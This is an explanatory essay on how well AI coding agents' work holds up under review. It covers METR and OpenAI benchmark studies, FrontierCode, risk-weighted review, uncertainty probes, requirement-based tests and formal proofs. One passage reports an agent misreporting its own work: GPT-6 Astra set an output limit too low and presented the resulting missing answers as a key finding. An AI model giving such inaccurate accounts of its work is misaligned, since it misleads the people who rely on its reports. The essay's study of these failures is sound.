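METR, an AI evaluator, doubted this and compared the two standards directly. For its *Research Update*, published in August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and 3 from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent did not see the tests those developers had written.

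One task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. A family emoji looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several emoji joined together. The agent's function checks whether the text has zero characters, but its method of counting them always gives at least one. The check therefore never has any effect, so it is harmless and no test can detect it. The agent also checked the type of every input, which the human version does not do. These type checks could be useful or clutter, depending on the project's conventions.

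The agent's code passed all the developers' tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the changes, including 4 that had passed, and found none ready to merge. The table shows the share of changes with each type of fault.

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
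| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Problems with formatting, style checks or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

The core logic was right in only 3 of the 15 changes, and all 3 still needed other work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get a test-passing change ready to merge, about a third of the time the whole task originally took.

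Writing documentation in a project's standard format and satisfying its style checks are among the most template-like parts of programming. In most of the changes that passed, the agent had solved the harder part but neglected this routine work. But four changes are a very small sample, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR's own staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, judged the code, and they knew that an AI had written it.

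### 296 changes and four maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison that fixed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by agents. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The changes covered 95 issues, and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. The human fixes for these issues changed only about 17 lines on average.

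The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested revisions. METR did not tell them who had written it. The projects' automated checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests. Because METR had not prompted the agents to write proper tests, it also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

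METR counted every change that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. To check this assumption, it had maintainers read 31 such changes across 27 issues. They found only one issue where valid code had failed the tests.

Reviewers can also turn down good code. To measure how often they did, METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them, although they judged the average human change to be about 90% of the way to a mergeable one. METR treats 68% as the most an author could expect from these reviewers, and divides by it:

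adjusted rate = share of tasks with an accepted change / 0.68

If maintainers accept an agent's code on 34 of 100 tasks, the adjusted rate is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. The test scores don't need this adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the share of tasks where the code passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their code on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

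The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject good code by agents as often as good code by people, and it depends on only 47 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty. Using those two values instead of 68% would give a gap of about 16 or 30 points, so the gap remains but its size is uncertain. It also appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of the difference between projects may be due to how strict those reviewers were.

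METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because few tasks in the benchmark take a person very long. The evidence that acceptance improved more slowly than test scores is even weaker, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

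### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not fix the issue or had bugs of its own, which METR calls a failure of core functionality; it broke other code; or its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of failures shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on far more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more failures of core functionality among the changes that passed. With Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5, released between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

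One would expect this order if training on problems with tests mostly improves what the tests can check. But a failure of "core functionality" is not always a failure of logic. A model can leave the issue unfixed because it reasoned badly or because it never learned about an unwritten rule, and the maintainers would give the same reason in both cases. METR also did not sort the tasks into logic-heavy and template-like ones.

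METR does not conclude that the models could not write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR expects that better prompts would solve many of the quality problems. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

METR measured how often poor code passes the tests, but OpenAI found that the tests also often reject good code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

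In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For one task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a solution that names the function anything else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

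Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The tests for one task required an input called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled this input from a later version of Django, a website framework. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce fixes from the benchmark. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had been trained on more of the benchmark, and OpenAI stopped reporting benchmark results in February 2026.

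OpenAI audited only tasks that a model had struggled with, so its audit does not necessarily contradict METR's finding that valid code failed the tests for only 1 issue in 27. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the benchmark. METR did not choose its 27 issues at random either. If its shortcut wrongly rejected more code than METR estimated, the true gap between tests and maintainers would be somewhat smaller than 24 points.

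OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if every task the best model failed was broken, it must also have passed broken tasks making up at least about a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these passes were possible because the tests were too weak. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewing engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass.

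### Maintainers who write the grading rules

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, has maintainers write down their standards once, because asking them to review every new model's code would be slow and expensive. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects and spent over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, because the agent is supposed to work out what the maintainer wants from the same material a human contributor would have.

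| What FrontierCode grades | How |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the names the agent chose |
| No damage to existing code | Commands that must run without an error |
| Clean build, formatting and style | The project's own checks |
| Useful tests | The agent's tests must fail on the original code |
| Scope | Limits on which files, and how many lines, the agent may change |
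| Code quality | A language model grades the change by the maintainer's written rules |

The rule about useful tests would catch a common fault in merged performance fixes, whose accompanying tests often passed on the old code too. For code quality, the expert's judgement is indirect, because a language model applies the rules. A model acting as judge can miss a great deal, as it did with the faulty trading programs. To make the rules harder to game, the maintainers wrote deliberately bad solutions designed to pass and unusual but valid ones that should not fail. They also wrote four solutions of differing quality to check that the scores ranked them correctly.

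Maintainers marked each rule as blocking or non-blocking. A blocking rule covers a problem that would stop them from merging the change, such as wrong behaviour, poor performance or edits to unrelated files. If a change breaks any blocking rule, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the rules that it meets.

One task shows how small a blocking fault can be. The agent had to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ program and use it wherever the program printed a warning. In simplified form, the maintainer wanted longer warnings to look like this:

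```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something like this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

`LOG_WARNING` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages, so both versions print the same text to the same place and no test of the program's current behaviour could distinguish them. If a maintainer later makes `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, the second line of the warning will still go to `std::cerr`. The task is close to a find-and-replace and involves almost no logic, but the model's solution scored zero. Some maintainers would merge it anyway, since the fault takes a minute to fix.

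The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that also gives a score of zero to agents that look up a solution online.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version on 27 October. It covers 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking rules, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Many of the new rules concern thoroughness, meaning unstated requirements that an agent could work out from the request and the code. For example, a request may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another. If the billing company's invoices used the same wrong coupon date as its refunds, a thorough agent asked to correct the refunds would notice the error in the invoices too.

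Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. The other six models in Cognition's comparison lost between 19 and 26.5 points. Extra blocking rules may explain part of this pattern, because errors compound faster for weaker models. If a strong model has an independent 98% chance of meeting each rule, going from ten rules to fourteen lowers its chance of meeting them all from 82% to 75%. For a weaker model with a 95% chance per rule, the drop is from 60% to 49%.

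According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0 in November. The score combines how often a model clears every blocking rule with the points it earns when it does, so it is not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. For example, a model that cleared every blocking rule in 60% of its attempts and earned 80% of the points on those attempts would score 48%.

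The score also combines wrong behaviour with faults of scope, testing and style. The underlying rules distinguish them, but a score of 49.1% doesn't show how many failures came from bad logic. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, keeps the tasks private. This protects the benchmark from leaks but prevents outsiders from checking most of the rules.

Human code also falls short of these standards. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition reports that it often found subtle edge cases when reviewing the merged versions, and in one case an agent found a security hole.

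### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has graded models on work that its staff regularly do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports the November results for six models. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports scores from an earlier round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The score is the share of an employee's grading criteria that the output meets. Epoch AI would still reject or send back work that scores 65%, and the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. The tasks include graphic design and research planning as well as coding, so the averages are weak evidence about programming alone. The averages also do not separate errors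 of logic from errors of scope, testing or style.

Hong and colleagues found that models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that needs judgement. They had to drop one task, producing a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

Models did much worse when they had to decide whether their own results made sense. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It could have fixed this by changing one number, without any difficult reasoning, but it instead reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

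## Where human review is most needed

Tests, scanners and maintainers each catch some errors and miss others, and few teams have time to review all of an agent's code equally carefully. A team can decide what to read by estimating how much harm each change would probably do if nobody read it. Sorting changes into logic and boilerplate is a poor way to decide, because some of the most harmful mistakes occur in code that looks routine.

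### Expected harm

The estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = *d* × *m* × *c*

Here *d* is the chance that a change contains a defect, *m* is the chance that automatic checks miss it, and *c* is the cost if it reaches the product.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 2 out of every 100 routine changes contain a defect and automatic checks catch 90% of those defects, so 0.2 defects escape on average. Suppose also that 8 out of every 100 changes to business rules contain a defect and the checks catch only 40%, so 4.8 escape. If every escaped defect does the same harm, rule changes cause 24 times as much harm as an equal number of routine changes, so the team should read the rule changes first. The higher defect rate accounts for a factor of four and the weaker checks for a factor of six.

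The order reverses if the routine changes are permission settings whose failure does 50 times as much harm as a wrong business rule. If a wrong rule counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.2 × 50 = 10 for the permission settings and 4.8 for the rules.

The same numbers show the value of better tests. A new model that made half as many mistakes in business rules would reduce escaped defects from 4.8 to 2.4. With the current model, tests that caught 90% of the mistakes in business rules would reduce escaped defects to 0.8.

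Real values of *m* are hard to find, but they are probably high for business rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

A company can estimate *d* from its own history by counting how often it had to fix each kind of change, but this count will miss some silent failures.

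### The billing service, piece by piece

The table applies the rule to parts of the billing service. All the numbers are again invented.

| Part of the code | Chance of a defect | Chance that checks miss it | Cost if it escapes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer endpoint: storing the form fields | 1% | 5% | $500 | $0.25 |
| Refund report: call to a library function | 5% | 2% | $1,000 | $1 |
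| Refund function: date of the coupon check | 10% | 60% | $1,000 | $60 |
| Customer endpoint: consent to marketing | 10% | 90% | $5,000 | $450 |
| Website's permission to use the invoice files | 5% | 80% | $50,000 | $2,000 |

The customer endpoint appears near both ends of the list because its visible code is very safe, but a missing rule about consent could be expensive. A single label for the whole endpoint would be misleading. The coupon error costs $1,000 if 200 customers each receive $5 too much. The permission could let an attacker or a faulty program delete every customer's invoices.

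These guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, which might swap neighbouring rows. An error of that size would not move the stored fields above the permission, because they differ by a factor of 8,000.

Review time also matters. Suppose a five-minute check of the permission would find 80% of its defects, and a twenty-minute check of the coupon rule would find half. The first check would prevent an average of $1,600 of harm and the second $30. Reviewers' time is therefore often best spent on short settings with serious consequences, even though they contain almost no logic.

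*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a real error of this kind. An AI model wrote 163 lines of permission code, which passed the project's automatic checks, and the developer approved it. A later, stricter review found two serious faults, including a list of permitted tools that omitted five common ones. This single case doesn't show how often such faults occur.

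### Uncertainty as a guide for reviewers

A model's uncertainty would be a convenient guide to which programs need human review, because software can measure it for every program with little computation. *Code Is More Than Text* scores each program by the average entropy of its five most uncertain tokens, then tests how well the score separates wrong programs from correct ones.

The paper measures this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong program has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A useless score gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. For example, if two wrong programs score 1.9 and 0.4 and three correct ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the wrong program scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

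For Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, the average AUROC for detecting wrong programs from token uncertainty over four benchmarks was 0.728 with all tokens, 0.716 with code alone and 0.375 with comments alone. The last value is below 0.5 because comment tokens tended to be more uncertain in correct programs than in wrong ones, so uncertainty in comments is not a warning sign.

Uncertainty scores with an AUROC of 0.728 would help a reviewer only moderately. Suppose 5% of programs are wrong, and the scores of wrong and correct programs follow two bell curves of equal width. Reading the most uncertain fifth of the programs would then cover just under half of the wrong ones, compared with about a fifth of them if the reviewer chose programs at random.

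The AUROC also varied by benchmark. It was 0.813 on introductory APPS problems but only 0.570, little better than chance, on the beginner exercises in MBPP. Qwen3-14B solved 54% of the MBPP tasks by itself and 98% when the researchers gave it a correct plan, so it could nearly always turn a correct plan into working code. The plans may also have supplied details that the tasks left out. Either way, entropy was a poor signal that the model was solving the wrong problem.

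Running the code gave a better signal on these exercises. Each model wrote ten tests for its own program, and the share of failed tests served as a second score. The model also wrote several plans for the same task, and disagreement between them served as a third. Combining all three scores raised the average AUROC for Qwen3-14B to 0.800. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the combination reached 0.748 on MBPP, but fell to 0.617 without the tests and only to 0.746 without entropy.

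Researchers with access to a model's internal state can do better. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* describes probes, small classifiers that learn to predict from this state whether the model's program is correct. At best, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 on contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Under the same bell-curve assumption, reading the fifth of programs that the probe rated most likely to be wrong would cover about four-fifths of the wrong ones. But probes often did worse on tasks unlike those they were trained on, and the thesis reports that this problem largely remained for real software projects.

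The thesis also tested whether probes can point to the faulty line. In programs already known to be wrong, probes in the best setting ranked the faulty line among the three most suspicious 81% of the time. The task was much harder when correct programs were mixed in, which is the situation a reviewer faces.

Automatically rewriting code when a model seems uncertain about it can make the code worse. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, had three small models rewrite a program whenever a probe rated it as too uncertain. This lowered pass@1 in five of six experiments, because the models often replaced a correct program with a wrong one. On HumanEval, for example, Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 39% to 29%, a difference of three problems in a test of only 31.

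When the models rewrote programs that had failed tests, pass@1 rose in all six experiments, by about 6 to 26 percentage points. Some of this improvement was almost guaranteed because the models had up to five attempts and stopped when a program passed the tests, so the result is close to an ordinary pass@5 score.

A false alarm does less harm when a person responds to it, since reading a correct program takes time but does not break it. Rakasi and colleagues suggest using uncertainty scores to decide when to run more resource-intensive checks. Neither they nor the other researchers tested whether these scores help human reviewers find more faults.

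Even a good uncertainty score estimates only *d*, not whether tests would catch an error or how much harm it would do. All of these methods miss some confident errors. A model that prorates the full price by default may show very little uncertainty, and the tests it writes will probably check for the same wrong refund.

### Asking another model to review the code

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of plausible-looking patches (proposed fixes), some correct and some wrong. At its high effort setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, but in 16 of those reviews it had described the defect. It may have treated the behaviour as something the issue did not require. A person could have caught these defects by reading the review comments as well as the verdict.

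The models also rejected 27 patches that counted as correct, but in 24 of those cases they pointed to a real defect. The official fix had the same defect in 18 of the 24. People should therefore treat a model's review as a list of things to check, whatever its final recommendation.

Models are much less reliable when a fault depends on a convention that the code doesn't mention. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested functions that were wrong only by the standards of their field. One prorated an insurance premium by dividing by 365 even in leap years, although the convention was to use the actual number of days in the year. For a $1,200 premium with 183 days left in a leap year, the correct share is $600, but the function would return $601.64. Another function scheduled aircraft maintenance only after a plane had passed both its limit on flying hours and its limit on flights, although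 passing either one should have triggered it.

In an experiment with models from different families, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. A flat tax rate was easier to spot because the arithmetic itself looked wrong. The coupon fault in the refund function is more like the insurance example, because only the company's policy shows which date is right.

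### How people review AI-written code

Controlled evidence on how many faults people find in AI-written code is scarce. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested the related question of whether people read code differently when they believe that an AI wrote it. They tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. Labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool, but people had written all the code. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the code.

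Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, especially when it was complex. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. The label did not change how far their eyes jumped between points, the study's measure of thoroughness. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they spent longer on it.

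Participants who trusted AI more tended to expect few logical errors and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic more closely. Of the fourteen participants who used the prompt shown in the label, seven compared the code with it as a requirement and seven used it only to understand the code. Comparing the code with the prompt is essential for finding silent failures, although it can't reveal a rule that the prompt omits.

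The researchers planted faults in the files, such as a wrong variable or function call, but did not count how many the participants found, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped. Khojah and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. In another, reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when the code was labeled as machine-written, which is risky if the same agent wrote both.

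Reviewers who read only the changed lines will miss some errors, such as the same coupon fault left in the invoice code. To catch these errors, they have to know the code outside the change.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined how often human reviewers of agent pull requests mention existing code that the change had not touched. Software searched 92,042 review comments in 2,034 GitHub repositories for the names of untouched functions, files and other items, and found them in 6.5% of the comments. In one case, an agent had edited documentation about a function, and the reviewer recommended highlighting a different function, defined in a file outside the pull request.

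These comments were more common in larger repositories, with the odds rising by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. If the share were 5% in a repository with 100 code files, it would be about 6.6% in one with 1,000. Pull requests by people showed a similar pattern, so reviewers do not seem to refer to other code much more often when they review agents' work. The 6.5% is a low estimate of how often reviewers refer to other code, because the software missed many references. It also does not measure how many faults reviewers find this way, since a comment can mention other code without identifying an error.

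Older research on human-written code suggests that the choice of reviewer matters. Farrag cites a finding that software modules had more defects after release when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. Other research found that most problems raised in reviews concern how easy the code is to understand and change, rather than what it does. The best-qualified reviewer for the refund function may be an accountant, even one who doesn't read Python.

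### Tests written from requirements

The accountant can still check a list of examples. In each example, a customer moves from the $60 plan to the $30 plan with ten days left in a thirty-day month.

| Situation | Refund |
|---|---|
| No coupon | $10 |
| 25% coupon, valid all month | $5 |
| 25% coupon that expired on the fifteenth | $5 |
| Free trial | $0 |
| Month not paid | $0 |

An agent can turn each row into a unit test, and only the test for the expired coupon exposes the faulty function. The list should come from the company's policy, because if the expected results were copied from the program's output, the tests would pass even if the program were wrong.

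Models can help derive expected results from written requirements. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tested five models on ten real bugs in a Java library. For each bug, they compared the code before and after the fix and described the correct behaviour in ordinary language. The models then wrote code to calculate the right result for any input, without seeing the library's code or any examples.

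On average, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the researchers' reference on 89% of the test cases, and the weakest, Mistral 7B, agreed on 66%. Results varied widely by bug. All five models were perfect on a problem about time zones, but none did well on one where the program had to choose a number type by counting digits. They also had trouble with a rule about blank spaces, although its description was rated the clearest. Ma and Eisty found no clear link between ambiguity and accuracy, but ten bugs are too few to rule one out. Newer models would probably do better.

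At 89% accuracy, about one expected result in nine is wrong. If the program is correct, the test fails, and an agent that trusts the test may change correct code to match it. If the program has the same mistake as the test, the test passes and the mistake goes unnoticed. Even the researchers' reference, written with knowledge of the fix, matched the library's actual behaviour on only 96% of the cases.

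In property-based testing, a programmer states a property, something that should always be true of the code, and software searches for inputs that break it. This removes the need to specify an expected result for each input. An agent can also propose the properties. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues used this method in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* to find bugs in widely used packages, including NumPy and SciPy, and developers have already fixed several of them. The researchers checked the findings extensively by hand before reporting them, because a broken property may only mean that the agent guessed the wrong property.

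One obvious property of the refund function is that a refund can't be negative or exceed what the customer paid. Testing for this would expose the Java version whose number overflow produces a refund of −$6.57. It would not expose the coupon fault, because the $10 refund is between zero and the $45 the customer paid. A more specific property would expose that fault, namely that a coupon's expiry date must not affect the refund if the coupon was valid at the start of the month. An agent could write that test in seconds, but only someone who knows the policy could confirm that the property is right.

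### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input a program permits, whereas tests try only particular ones. A programmer or a model states a property in a formal language and writes a proof that the code has it, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this method suits language models well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Kleppmann would prefer such proofs to human review of AI-written code.

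Formal verification used to take experts years, so it was impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, one project used software to convert existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof and, in the process, found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

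EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The guarantee may not hold on a real machine that differs from this model in an important way.

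The faulty refund function could also have a proof that it never crashes. To rule out the coupon fault, the proof would need a specification of the correct refund. For a paid month that is not a free trial, and a move to a cheaper plan, it could be:

refund = ⌊(*amount paid* − *new price*) × *time left* / *length of month*⌋

The brackets mean that the company drops fractions of a cent. The specification must also define the amount paid, using any coupon valid at the start of the month. If an agent instead defined it using coupons valid today, it could prove that the faulty function meets the specification, and the checker would rightly accept the proof.

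Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have no obvious reason to understate what proofs can do. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, also supports formal verification but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

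Some programs already have a trustworthy specification. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows a public standard. A company's refund policy has no such standard, so a person has to decide what the policy is and check that the examples, properties or formula express it. This should take much less time than reading all the code, as long as the agent can't change the approved specification or tests without another review.

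### Reviewing everything or choosing

The main argument for reviewing everything is that nobody knows *d*, *m* and *c* in advance. A team that did not review boilerplate would never discover that the customer endpoint fails to record consent. It might also miss a routine update that removes a function another program depends on. Research cited by Farrag also found that reviews spread knowledge of a project among its developers, and that projects with low review coverage had more defects after release, though other differences between the projects may explain the defects.

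Requiring someone to approve every change does not ensure that anyone reads it carefully. Most agent pull requests in the AIDev collection had no review comments, and users often merged their own agent's work within an hour. Cawley (2026), in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, reports a study's conclusion that verification has not kept pace with the growth of AI-generated code. If reviewers divide their attention equally among all changes, each change will get less of it as agents write more code.

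In the first example, 5.0 defects escape the automatic checks across 100 routine changes and 100 rule changes. A reviewer with ten hours could spend three minutes on each change. If this catches a fifth of the defects, 4.0 remain. If the reviewer instead skips the routine changes, spends six minutes on each rule change and finds two-fifths of the defects there, about 3.1 remain. These detection rates are invented, and the eye-tracking experiment suggests that more time does not always mean more careful reading. The advantage of reviewing only the rule changes also disappears if the skipped changes include one very damaging error.

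Selective review is the better policy when time is short, as long as the team sorts changes by their possible consequences and not by how routine they look. The team also needs to check for sorting mistakes, for example by reading a random sample of the changes it would otherwise skip. If a reviewer carefully checks 30 of these and finds no defects, the true defect rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. With 300 changes and no defects, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

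Even a 1% defect rate is too high if one mistake could expose or delete every customer's records. A person who knows the intended behaviour should therefore check every change to code that handles permissions, payments or data deletion, not just a sample.
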